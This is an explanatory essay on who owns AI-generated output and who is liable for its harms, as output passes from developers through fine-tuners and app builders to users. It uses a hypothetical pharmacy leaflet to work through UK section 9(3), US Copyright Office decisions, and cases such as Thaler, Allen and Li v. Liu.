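# Who gets the credit and who takes the blame for AI output: developers, fine-tuners, app builders and users

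## The companies and people behind one AI output

Several parties usually contribute to an AI system's output. One company trains a general-purpose model, another may adapt it to a particular field, another builds a product around it, and a user types the request. The output may have an owner if it is valuable, and someone may have to pay damages if it copies another person's work or causes an injury. Legislators, courts and scholars use several tests to decide who owns the output or who pays, and the tests do not always lead to the same party.

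The companies and people behind an AI output occupy four positions, or layers. The developer trains the general-purpose model, or foundation model. The fine-tuner trains an existing model further for a narrower purpose. The app builder builds a product on a model and offers it to others. The user is the person whose prompt produces the output.

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model that produces text and pictures, and a fine-tuner trains it further on medical text. An app builder turns the result into a leaflet maker and sells it to pharmacies. A pharmacist uses it to make an illustrated leaflet about a children's medicine, and the leaflet sells widely. It contains a drawing copied from a copyrighted work, which nobody asked for, and it states a wrong dose, which injures a child. Who owns the leaflet, who is responsible for the copying, and who pays for the injury?

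### From training data to leaflet

In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) divide the production of generative AI into eight stages. People create works or other information, and someone converts these into digital data and gathers the data into training sets. A developer trains a base model on them. Someone may fine-tune the model, and someone releases it or builds it into a service, where users generate outputs. The remaining stage is alignment, further training that fits the model to human preferences or usage policies. Stages can repeat, branch and feed back into one another. The illustrator whose drawing turns up in the leaflet is at the start of this chain and may have no contract with anyone else in it.

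A model consists largely of parameters, numbers that set how strongly the parts of a network influence one another. Training adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs share statistical patterns with the training examples. To write text, the model uses the words so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After "once upon a", the most likely token is probably "time". The model generates the number in a dosing instruction the same way. Unless someone has supplied a reliable source, it produces a plausible number without looking it up.

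The pharmacist never asked for the copied drawing, so its appearance needs further explanation. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorized a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. They call it extraction if a user deliberately draws the copy out, and regurgitation if the copy appears regardless of what the user intended. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, OpenAI called the newspaper's prompting "misuse", which would make the user the cause. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that memorization happens during training, so the copy is already in the model before anyone types a prompt. Decisions about training data and method affect how much a model memorizes, and filters in the finished product affect how much of that material reaches users. They take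 no position on who should win such lawsuits, but their account means that the copy could have been prevented at more than one layer.

The fine-tuner trains the model further on a smaller, specialised collection, here medical text. This changes the parameters again and can make the model much better at medical writing, but the model still retains much of what it learned from the developer's training, possibly including the drawing.

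The app builder usually works on the model's inputs and outputs rather than its parameters. It writes a system prompt, a set of instructions sent with every request. It may add retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents, such as official medicine information, and inserts the relevant passages alongside the user's request. It may also filter the outputs before anyone sees them.

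System prompts have their own layers. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy in which the developer's instructions take precedence over the app builder's, and the app builder's over the user's. If an app builder's prompt calls for healthy recipes, a user who asks what to cook will get healthy recipes. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* similarly ranks instructions from OpenAI, "developers" (here meaning app builders) and users.

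Each party generally sees only the instructions it wrote, but the ones it can't see also affect the output. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. They measured how the models described the groups and how they ranked them in 40 scenarios about sharing out resources. All six models described the groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and the rankings could also shift further from the baseline. The experiment measured bias, so its results can't be used to estimate error rates in medicine leaflets. But it shows that the same information can have different effects depending on which layer supplies it. An app builder's instruction to keep every leaflet to one page could make the model leave out a table of doses by body weight, and the pharmacist would not know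 the instruction existed.

The pharmacist's prompt comes last. It sets the leaflet's subject and perhaps its style, and the pharmacist can read, correct or discard the leaflet before it goes out.

### What each party knows

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study with funding from Microsoft, set out how knowledge divides along such a chain. Developers know their models' limits and known failures but not how people will use them. App builders fit the model to the setting where harm occurs, often with less technical skill than the developer. Users know their own purpose best and may be ignorant of faults that someone further back has already found. For the leaflet, the division looks roughly like this:

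| Layer | Can see | Can change | Usually cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its training data, test results and base instructions | The base model and its built-in safeguards | Which leaflets pharmacists will make, and for which patients |
| Fine-tuner | Its medical texts, its own tests and the developer's documentation | The model's behaviour in the medical field | Everything in the base training data; the app builder's later instructions |
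| App builder | Its own instructions, retrieval documents and filters | Those same parts, and the choice of model | What either round of training left in the model |
| User | The prompt and the finished leaflet | The request, and the text before it goes out | The hidden instructions, the training data and faults found upstream |

Reed and colleagues add a fifth position, the recipient, who bears the effects but had no part in producing them. In the example, the recipient is the child.

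They also give three reasons why a user may never learn of a risk. A company may keep what it knows confidential, it may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from a combination of parts. For example, the fine-tuner's texts might give doses in milligrams while the app builder's instructions call for spoonfuls. Neither choice is wrong by itself, but the conversion between them can go wrong in the leaflet, and testing either part alone could miss the error.

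One company can cover several of the four layers. OpenAI, for example, trains models, supplies them to other firms and runs its own chatbot. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, distinguishes systems that one organisation builds in-house, systems that use another company's model through an application programming interface (API), and systems that a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a customer. An API lets the app builder's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. A company that covers every layer in-house has no outside partner to learn from or blame, though its departments may still withhold information from one another.

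How a model reaches the app builder also affects what its developer can do later. A developer that hosts the model can update it, restrict it or cut off a customer, but one that publishes the parameters, making the model "open-weight", cannot see or recall the copies others run on their own machines.

### Two meanings of "deployer"

Many laws and papers use "deployer" for someone in this chain, but they don't all mean the same party. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Under this definition, the pharmacy is the deployer. The app builder is a "provider" because it puts the leaflet maker on the market under its own name. More specifically, it is a "downstream provider" because it integrates a model into its system.

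Reed and colleagues find this usage unhelpful and keep "deployer" for the firms between developer and user that adapt a model for a more specific purpose. By their definition, the app builder is a deployer but the pharmacy is not. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced, would cover both. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for their own use, as the pharmacy does, or for use by a third party, as the app builder does.

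A reader who misses the difference can easily assign a duty to the wrong business. Roles can also change later. The EU Act treats a downstream party that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

### The accountability horizon

The gaps in the table reflect what Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call a party's "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which it cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but may know nothing past that. The pharmacist knows the app builder, and the app builder knows the fine-tuner and probably the name of the developer. The developer may never have heard of the leaflet maker, let alone this pharmacy.

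Even if each party knew who the others were, it would still lack information about what they did. This undermines risk assessment, a common method of regulation. Assessing the leaflet maker properly requires knowing how pharmacists use it and how its model was developed, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no single party knows enough about both. They add that typically nobody controls the whole chain, even where some members have a great deal of influence, and that its members can change from one use to the next.

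The companies create part of the horizon themselves. Cobbe and colleagues observe that a large provider depends little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on it for a critical function. The provider can therefore offer take-it-or-leave-it terms, keep the right to change or withdraw its service, and disclaim responsibility for the results of its use. Brown notes that small businesses at the customer's end of the chain may lack the power, access or capability to fix the risks in what they sell. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes each boundary between organisations as a source of secrecy and missing documentation, and as an opportunity to deflect blame. Software agents that start further agents make this worse, because the chain can grow faster than anyone can trace it.

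To fix some of this, Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it moves between companies and adopting "know your customer" checks like those in banking, in which a provider asks its customers what they intend to do. The researchers concede that such checks reach only a step or two along the chain. A developer could learn that the app builder serves pharmacies, but would be unlikely to learn that a pharmacist is about to publish a children's dose.

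### What the maps of the chain show

Cobbe and colleagues based their argument on how cloud services and software development work, and did not measure how far along the chain any company can see. Later research has measured parts of the chain.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) produced the largest map of these organisations in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started from 36 large model providers, gathered more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the relationships that the documents reported. After filtering, the network has 4,520 organisations. Among companies, the best-connected tenth hold about 80% of the documented ties. One entry traces OpenAI's models to the Chinese company ByteDance in two steps, through a Microsoft licence.

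The 80% figure counts reported relationships, not sales, and the choice of starting points biases the map towards big model companies. The map leaves out private deals, and Cen and colleagues dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, so a small firm selling leaflet software to pharmacies might well be missing. The map is good evidence that a few large companies are involved in a great many products, but much weaker evidence about small firms.

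For those, the better evidence comes from Hugging Face, a platform where people share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models there and found large family trees, in which one fine-tuned model becomes the parent of the next. Over successive generations, the documentation tends to get shorter and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of adaptation away from the original, whereas the model behind the leaflet went through a single round of fine-tuning.

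Documentation of where these models come from is sparse. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on the platform and found that 29.6% name a base model in their metadata, while only 7.1% declare their training datasets. Some models have no base to name, and fewer than one in twelve had received a single "like", so many of the undocumented ones probably have few users. Still, a fine-tuner who wanted to know whether the illustrator's drawing was in the training data would often find no record to check. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that people check a base model's identity through metadata and reputation rather than by technical inspection. If the label is wrong, the error can be passed on with the model.

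### The legal vocabulary

Owning a leaflet mostly means holding its copyright, the right to copy and sell the work and to stop others from doing so. If a work has no owner, anyone may copy it.

Liability is the legal duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying money. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, so a manufacturer may have to compensate someone harmed by a defective product even if it took every precaution. Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed, typically an employee of the liable party.

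More than one party may be liable for the same injury. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that party must then try to recover the others' shares. If one of the companies has gone bankrupt, the child's family can still seek the whole sum from another liable party.

None of these terms determines which of the four layers a court should choose. Lawmakers, judges and scholars use three broad tests to make that choice, for both credit and blame. The arrangements test assigns responsibility to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the output. The control test assigns it to whoever determined, or could have determined, what the output contains. The benefit test assigns it to whoever gains from the activity that produced the output.

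## The arrangements test: who set up the making of the work

Section 9(3) of the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* sets an arrangements test for works that a computer generates without a human author. The legal author is whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work", and the author is normally the first owner of the copyright. The test could therefore decide who owns the copyright in the pharmacist's leaflet. Ong, in *The UK's Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works*, counts only one court ruling on what the quoted phrase means, in a dispute about a video game. The government now proposes to remove the section, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

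### From work to owner

Section 9(3) applies only to literary, dramatic, musical or artistic works. The leaflet's text is a literary work and its pictures are artistic works. Such works must also be original, which in current British law means that the author made free and creative choices and left a personal touch on the result.

The court then has to rule out a human author. If the pharmacist wrote the leaflet and used AI only to tidy the wording, the pharmacist is the author in the ordinary way and section 9(3) does not apply. But a pharmacist who names the medicine and the intended readers, and leaves the rest to the software, has probably supplied only an idea. *Ownership of AI-generated content in the UK* (2024), an article by the law firm A&O Shearman, compares a user who asks for a short story about a fairy to someone who gives a novelist a plot outline. The novelist owns the novel,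 because copyright protects the expression of an idea and not the idea itself. American and Chinese authorities have reached different answers about more elaborate prompting.

If there is no human author, the court asks who undertook the necessary arrangements. That person gets copyright for 50 years from the end of the year the work was created, so copyright in a leaflet generated in 2026 would expire at the end of 2076. A human author's copyright lasts for life plus 70 years. Unlike a human author, the person who made the arrangements has no moral rights, such as the right to be named.

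### Why Parliament rewarded arrangements

The government did not originally want this rule. Goold (2021), in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*, recounts that a 1986 white paper listed three possible authors: the creator of the program, the source of the data and the person running the computer. The government concluded that the ordinary rules could determine which of them was the author, and that output involving no human skill or effort deserved no copyright.

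According to *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025), the computing industry lobbied for a right in computer output like the one that protects sound recordings and films. Lobbyists feared that the existing law, from 1956, gave such output too little protection unless a person directly controlled its conception and execution. Ong explains that investors worried competitors could copy the output freely without more protection.

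In November 1987 the trade and industry secretary, Lord Young, told the House of Lords that the new provisions would let people invest in AI systems "with confidence". The government had in mind output such as weather maps, statistical data and the results of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning. Such output could be difficult and expensive to produce at the time.

The lobbyists got copyright instead of a separate right, but the wording came close to what they had asked for. The original *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* also defined the author of a film or sound recording as the person who undertook the arrangements necessary for making it. That person could be a company whose staff did none of the filming.

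### The programmer and the player

In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), a High Court judgment published by The National Archives, Mr Justice Kitchin had to decide who was the author of the pictures shown on screen in Pocket Money, a video pool game. Its owner, Nova Productions, had sued over two similar games. In Pocket Money, the player turned a knob to aim the cue and pressed a button to take the shot.

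The program assembled each frame by laying images of the balls and cue over an image of the table, selecting the cue from stored images that showed it at different angles. Kitchin held that either the game's designer, a Mr Jones, had created these frames or his program had. If the program had, Jones had undertaken the necessary arrangements, because he had devised the look of the elements and the rules for combining them, and had written the code. The player also affected what appeared, since turning the cue changed the picture. But Kitchin wrote that "all he has done is to play the game", and found that the player had contributed no artistic skill or labour and had made none of the arrangements.

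The ruling is a weak precedent for generative AI. The dispute was between rival games companies, and no player claimed to own anything. Kitchin also applied section 9(3) only as an alternative, in case Jones was not the human author of the frames.

### Charts with a human author

A developer and a user later fought over ownership in the Court of Appeal case *THJ v Sheridan* (2023). The developer was Andrew Mitchell, whose program drew charts of the risk and price of financial options. Daniel Sheridan, who taught options trading in Chicago, had used the charts in presentations after his licence ended. Mitchell's side said Mitchell was the author under section 9(3). Sheridan's side answered that the user was the author, because the user chose which option to display and over what period.

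The court did not have to choose between them, because by the time of the appeal both sides accepted that Mitchell was the author if the charts were original. Lord Justice Arnold found that they were. The trial judge had asked whether Mitchell had exercised enough "skill and labour", the test British courts used at the time of *Nova*. Arnold instead applied a more demanding test, which asks whether the author made free and creative choices. Mitchell met it by choosing the layout, fonts and colours, though the creativity was so slight that only a close copy would infringe.

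Goold later observed that section 9(3) was no longer relevant to the case once the court had found a human author. Ong describes the section as a fallback that courts consider only after looking for a human author. So if the app builder's designers fixed the layout of every leaflet, the builder could claim ordinary copyright in that layout without proving who made the arrangements.

### The person who typed the prompt

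The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in March 2026 that when a general-purpose AI system responds to a prompt, the author under section 9(3) will "usually" be the person who entered the prompt. The department cited no ruling for this, and its opinion does not bind a court.

The statement appears to conflict with *Nova*, in which the person using the software had no claim. The two could be reconciled by looking at how much the program fixed in advance. Jones had decided what the table, balls and cues looked like and how they could combine, so the player could only choose from those options. The developer of a general model has not decided that there will be a leaflet about a children's medicine, let alone what it will contain.

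A&O Shearman similarly say, when discussing human authorship, that the maker of a system with a narrow application is likely to define more of the output and so has a stronger claim to have created it. They contrast older programs, whose instructions led directly to the result, with trained models, whose programmers have less control over the output.

This explanation fits both the pool game and the general chatbot. However, if whoever fixed more of the content always wins, the arrangements test is the same as the control test. Goold reads *Nova* roughly this way, as equating the necessary arrangements with artistic skill and labour. That reading is open to doubt, because Kitchin first said the player had contributed no artistic skill and then added that the player had made no arrangements either.

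Another explanation, which keeps the two tests separate, is that the arrangements must be for creating the particular work. Jones built his program to produce those frames, whereas a developer trains a general model without any particular leaflet in mind. Judges drew a similar distinction in the older cases about films and sound recordings.

### What counted as arranging a film or a record

*Slater v Wimmer* (2012), a judgment available on the legal database BAILII, sums up those cases. In *Century Communications v Mayfair Entertainment* (1993), a Hong Kong company paid for a film shot in China. A Chinese company controlled all the work there and hired the director and actors. The judge held that the Hong Kong company had undertaken the arrangements, because it had initiated the film, organised the activity needed to make it and paid for it. He refused to look only at what happened during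 the shooting.

Providing money is not enough on its own to meet the arrangements test. In *Beggars Banquet v Carlton Television* (1993), the judge accepted that providing finance was part of the arrangements. But he thought it well arguable that the person who made the arrangements was the one directly responsible for the production costs, not a bank that had lent the money.

The closest case to the app builder's position involved a recording for the ice dancers Torvill and Dean to skate to. According to 5RB's *A&M Records Ltd & Anr v Video Collection International Ltd*, a case summary by a barristers' chambers, the conductor commissioned and paid for the musical arrangements, booked the studio, and hired 51 musicians and a sound engineer. He still lost, because the judge held that the dancers' company had undertaken the arrangements for making the recording through a Mr Pullen, who engaged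 the conductor. The conductor had made the recording at his own expense, in return for a fee that would leave him a profit.

*Slater* concerned footage of a skydive near Everest. Slater filmed the skydive and decided where to point the camera. The judge held that Wimmer was the producer because he had started the project, paid most of Slater's travel costs and recruited others to record the trip. The company that ran the skydiving expedition was not the producer, because it had organised the event and not the filming. The judge called the question of who the producer is "highly fact sensitive" and warned against going too far up the chain, away from the making of the film. Wimmer and Slater owned the footage jointly, because since 1996 a film's principal director has been an author alongside its producer.

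These rulings favour whoever starts a project and takes responsibility for its cost, even if someone else carries it out. Kitchin did not rely on them when he applied section 9(3) in *Nova*, and a court might decide that computer output needs a different approach. But the wording is almost identical, and the lobbying history suggests that this was deliberate.

### Who arranged the leaflet?

The developer has a weak claim because it trained the model for general use and had no part in starting this leaflet. The leaflet could not exist without the model, but many films could not exist without a bank loan, and the loan does not make the bank the producer. The fine-tuner has a slightly stronger claim because it chose its medical texts with medical documents in mind, but it too had finished its work before anyone thought of the leaflet.

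The app builder has the best claim of the three companies. It designed a tool for making leaflets, wrote the instructions that shape each one, and probably pays for every use of the model. Yet the conductor did more than this for a single recording and lost to the side that had asked for it. An app builder that produces leaflets on request, for a fee, is in much the same position.

The app builder could still win if its software left the pharmacist almost nothing to decide. If the pharmacist only picked a medicine from a menu, and the app builder had settled the headings, the length, the order of the warnings and the style of the pictures, the pharmacist would look more like the player in *Nova*. The app builder could also win by generating a library of leaflets and selling them to pharmacies, because it would have started and paid for each leaflet before any pharmacist was involved.

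In the ordinary case, the user probably has the strongest claim. The pharmacist decided to have a leaflet made, chose its subject and used a paid service to produce it. If the pharmacist is an employee, the pharmacy may have the better claim, since it pays for the service and may have ordered the leaflet. The company that won in *Century Communications* also relied on other people to do the work.

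One leaflet can contain several copyrights. The app builder might own copyright in the layout as a human author's work. The pharmacist might own copyright in the generated text under section 9(3), and ordinary copyright in any passages the pharmacist wrote. Copyright in the copied drawing stays with whoever already held it. Contracts can change some of these results, and some developers disclaim any ownership of outputs.

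### Can a work be original without an author?

The arrangements test matters only if section 9(3) can apply to something. Goold argues that the section is either meaningless or unjustified. A literary or artistic work must be original, which requires a human author, and a computer-generated work by definition has none. The human author of an original text gets ordinary copyright without needing section 9(3), and a text that isn't original has nothing to protect.

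The pleadings in *THJ* contained this contradiction. Mitchell's side described the charts as his own intellectual creation but also called him their author under section 9(3), which applies only when no human author exists.

Section 9(3) would have some effect if it were an exception to the originality requirement. Goold doubts that the wording permits this reading, because Parliament placed the section among the rules on who owns copyright and did not add a new category of protected work. He also thinks the exception would be bad policy, because the originality requirement limits copyright's monopoly to works that deserve it. The law protects some unoriginal databases, but only if someone made a substantial investment in them. Section 9(3) has no such condition, and AI has made new works cheaper to produce.

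The main reply is that Parliament must have meant the section to do something, and A&O Shearman gather several suggestions for how it could. The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz treats the section as an exception to the originality requirement. Lionel Bently, another scholar, suggests that originality could mean something different here, such as "new" or "not copied". Goold objects that novelty belongs to patent law, and that the Act already has a separate "not copied" rule for films and recordings.

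The textbook *Copinger* instead judges originality by the skill and labour of the person who made the arrangements. This approach worked better under the older test. Now that the Court of Appeal requires free and creative choices, it is hard to see how booking and paying for a service would make a text original.

Another textbook, by Laddie, Prescott and Vitoria, proposes testing whether the work would have been original if a human had made it. A&O Shearman find this the most helpful approach, since it would protect a substantial text but not a simple line drawing of a triangle. It is probably the easiest to apply, although a judge would have to read it into the Act. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology thinks a court is unlikely to hold that section 9(3) can never apply, but concedes that nobody knows how a court would define an original work made entirely by a machine.

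### The proposal to remove the protection

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the government consulted on whether to keep, clarify or remove the protection in section 9(3). Of the online respondents who answered these questions, 78% opposed keeping it as it was. That figure is a poor guide to general opinion, because fewer than half of all respondents answered the questions and many responses followed templates circulated by interested groups. The lack of support from AI companies is more significant, since the section was supposed to encourage their investment. There was also very little evidence that anyone used it.

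About a third of respondents answered a question on how removal would affect their own organisation, and 41% of those predicted a negative effect, most commonly because it would cause confusion. Others proposed a shorter term of protection, generally between two and ten years.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology concluded that, without evidence of its continuing value, the protection should be removed. It gave no date for repeal and said it would keep monitoring how people use section 9(3). The section stays in force until Parliament repeals it.

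The department also compared the UK with other countries. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar provisions, which their courts have barely tested, and Goold adds Ireland. The United States and China have no such provision and attract more AI investment than the UK. A country can therefore attract investment without the rule, but these countries differ from the UK in too many other ways for the comparison to show what effect the rule has had there.

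If Parliament repeals the section, rivals could freely copy any part of the leaflet's text that had no human author. But an AI-generated audio version would still have copyright as a sound recording, and under the arrangements test that copyright would still belong to whoever undertook the arrangements for making it.

### Could the same test assign blame?

A court could use the arrangements test to decide who is liable for the copied drawing and the wrong dose. The test would be practical because contracts, emails and invoices can usually establish who started a project and who paid for it, without anyone having to work out what happened inside a model.

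But the test would usually select the pharmacist, who never asked for the drawing and could not see the app builder's hidden instructions. It would leave out the developer that chose the training data and the app builder that could have filtered the output. It would also treat a pharmacist who checked every dose the same as one who checked none.

The film cases make this problem worse, because the courts credited people who commissioned work and left others to carry it out. In *Century Communications*, the Hong Kong company got the credit for a film even though another company controlled the shooting. If the same reasoning decided blame, the party that delegated the work would be liable even if it had been careful, while a careless contractor would not be. The law sometimes holds people liable without fault, but starting a project is, on its own, a weak reason to do so.

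In *Slater v Wimmer*, the judge treated ownership and infringement separately. Wimmer became a co-owner of the footage because he had arranged the filming, but he and Slater each infringed the copyright by reproducing the footage without the other's consent. Likewise, the pharmacist could own the leaflet's text and still be liable to the illustrator for printing the drawing.

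## The control test for authorship: who decided what the work expresses

American law has no equivalent of section 9(3). The leaflet can have copyright only if a human is its author, and paying for it or starting the project does not make someone the author. Under the US Copyright Office's version of the control test, stated in January 2025 in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, AI output can have copyright only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". These elements are the particular words, shapes, colours and arrangement that convey an idea, not the idea itself.

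In the full report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, the office relied on older cases about people who commission works. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a nonprofit organisation thought of a sculpture and asked an artist to make it. The Supreme Court held that the artist was an author because he had turned the idea into a tangible work. An appeals court had already said that the organisation's detailed suggestions and directions were not enough to make it an author. These rulings favour the person who made the work, unlike the British film cases, which favoured whoever commissioned it.

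A client can be the author if the person they hire adds nothing creative. In *Andrien* (1991), a man gave a printer maps and directed in detail how to rescale and combine them. An appeals court concluded that he could be the author, because the printer had only transcribed what he had worked out.

### Why a prompt is normally not enough

The office concluded that prompts alone did not give users enough control to be authors, given the technology then generally available. A prompt describes what the user wants, and the system determines how to express it. As an example, the office prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also asked for fog, particular lighting and "highly detailed wood". The picture had the glasses and the pipe but not the wood. The prompt did not mention the cat's breed, colouring or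 pose, so the system supplied them, and it added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

Many users revise a prompt dozens or hundreds of times. The Copyright Office compared this to rolling dice again, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. The effort doesn't count, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that copyright rewards originality and not hard work. Picking the best result isn't enough either. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, told the office that someone who goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, is not its author.

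Three other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, disagreed about detailed prompts, arguing that a person who gives a system enough detail for the output to reflect their original conception should be its author. The office accepted that a prompt could contain expressive elements, but said the prompt didn't control what the system did with them.

This disagreement is partly about how closely outputs follow prompts, and that can change. The office said it might reach a different conclusion if users gained more control. It also noted that some products rewrite a prompt before the model receives it, which reduces the user's control. The leaflet maker similarly reduces the pharmacist's control by adding the app builder's hidden instructions to the request.

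### What does count

A user who does more than prompt can own part of the result. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses and gave the drawing to an AI system, with a prompt for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The office registered the resulting picture, *Rose Enigma*, but only for the parts of the drawing that were still visible in it, including the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems and leaves. The registration left out what the system had added, such as realistic lips and shadows.

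The office refused to register another picture, *Suryast*. The applicant had supplied a photograph and asked an AI app to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The original photograph was not clearly visible in the result.

Selecting and arranging AI material can also count as authorship. Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* combined the artist's own text with pictures from Midjourney, an AI image generator. The office recognised copyright in the text and in the way Kashtanova chose and arranged the words and pictures, but not in the individual pictures. It doesn't normally register a selection of only two or three elements, so a leaflet with one block of text and one picture would probably not qualify on this ground.

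Editing AI output counts as authorship if the changes are creative enough. Midjourney lets a user regenerate just one region of a picture with a new prompt. The office said that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let the user control individual elements, and that it would judge the results case by case. Someone who uses AI only to suggest an outline or remove an unwanted object from a scene keeps copyright in their own work.

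### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*: the machine as author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in a picture and named an AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The US Copyright Office refused, and in 2023 a federal court upheld the refusal because, by Thaler's own account, he had played no role in generating the picture.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 2025. Dunning, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright Protection* that the court relied on a longstanding reading of the Copyright Act, under which a human must have authored the work "in the first instance". The Act measures the length of copyright from the author's death, lets a widow or children exercise some of the author's rights, and requires applicants to state the author's nationality or domicile. The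 court reasoned that such provisions make sense only if authors are human. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*.

The Supreme Court's refusal to hear Thaler's case ended it but settled little for ordinary users. A refusal is not a ruling on the merits, and the D.C. Circuit had decided only that a machine cannot be the author. In *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, the law firm Munck Wilson says the remaining question is when the person who wrote the prompts can be the author.

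### *Allen v. Perlmutter*: at least 624 prompts

Jason Allen has put that question to a federal court in Colorado. In 2022 he used Midjourney to make a picture that won a state art competition. By his account, he entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four pictures each time, and Allen eventually chose one, generated variations of it and accepted one of those. He then touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it.

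The dispute is about how much of the picture Allen can claim. In its court brief of January 2026, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, the office said Allen could probably have registered his own changes if he had disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. It added that it had registered thousands of works made with AI. Allen insisted on registering the whole picture. He argued that his creative input was "on par with that expressed by other types of artists", according to *Theatre Dopera Spatial*, the office's final decision refusing registration.

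Allen told the office what kinds of instructions he had used, such as the subject, tone, colours and era. He would not disclose the wording, saying that to do so would be like explaining a magic trick. The office replied that his categories were ideas, and that nothing in the record showed that the first 623 prompts had affected how Midjourney handled the last one. It also cited Midjourney's documentation, according to which a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. In the documentation's examples, a single prompt for a "celadon owl pitcher" had produced twelve quite different pitchers.

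The case is a poor test of how much control a very detailed prompt can give, because the prompts are secret and the judge cannot compare what Allen asked for with what Midjourney produced. The judge also has to defer to the office's factual findings if the evidence reasonably supports them, so a ruling for the office might have little bearing on other users. The office also said that the case does not concern newer models, available since early 2025, that let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. With those models, an instruction can change the existing picture instead of producing an unrelated one, so the comparison with dice is less convincing.

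Both sides have finished their written arguments. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on May 28, according to another firm, Faegre Drinker, in *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

### The objection from luck

Allen's main objection is that copyright has always allowed for luck. A wildlife photographer doesn't decide when an animal will walk into the frame, and Jackson Pollock couldn't control where every drop of paint landed. An article in the National Law Review similarly points out that many artists adopt small random effects into their work. In a 1951 case about engravings, an appeals court suggested that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder could claim copyright in the resulting variation.

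The office replied that randomness alone does not rule out copyright. Copyright depends on who determined the expression. Pollock chose the colours and the number of layers, and used his own body to place the paint. The wildlife photographer chooses the location, angle and exposure. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a studio photograph because the photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light. The engraver in the thunder example also fits this reply, since he was making the engraving himself when his hand slipped.

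A photographer's copyright does not cover everything in the photograph. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), an appeals court held that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church in the picture. The Copyright Office similarly offered Allen copyright in his own contributions but not in the whole image.

The reply works less well for an ordinary phone snapshot. The photographer may choose little more than where to stand and when to tap, but American law requires only slight creativity, which most snapshots probably have. Allen almost certainly made more decisions than that. The best answer is that the photographer's few decisions directly fix what appears in the picture, while Allen's many decisions only made some kinds of picture more likely. Whether that difference should matter so much is debatable. The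 law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *Copyrighting AI and Art*, reports that critics accuse the office of refusing registration whenever AI had any part in the expression, whatever the person chose. The thousands of registrations show that this accusation is too broad, but they don't answer the narrower complaint that the office gives prompts almost no credit.

American courts usually deny that people who commission art are its authors, so comparing prompters with them doesn't help Allen. But when a court rejects the claim of someone who commissioned a sculpture, the sculptor can still own the copyright. If the office is right about Allen, nobody owns a copyright in the Midjourney image.

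### China and the European Union

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court also required a human author, but it found that the user was one. Li had made a picture with Stable Diffusion, another image generator, and sued Liu for using it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, Li had selected more than 150 prompts and then made further adjustments, and the court held that the picture reflected his personal expression. The court did not treat the model's designers as authors because they had made a tool and taken no part in making the picture. The ruling does not bind other Chinese courts.

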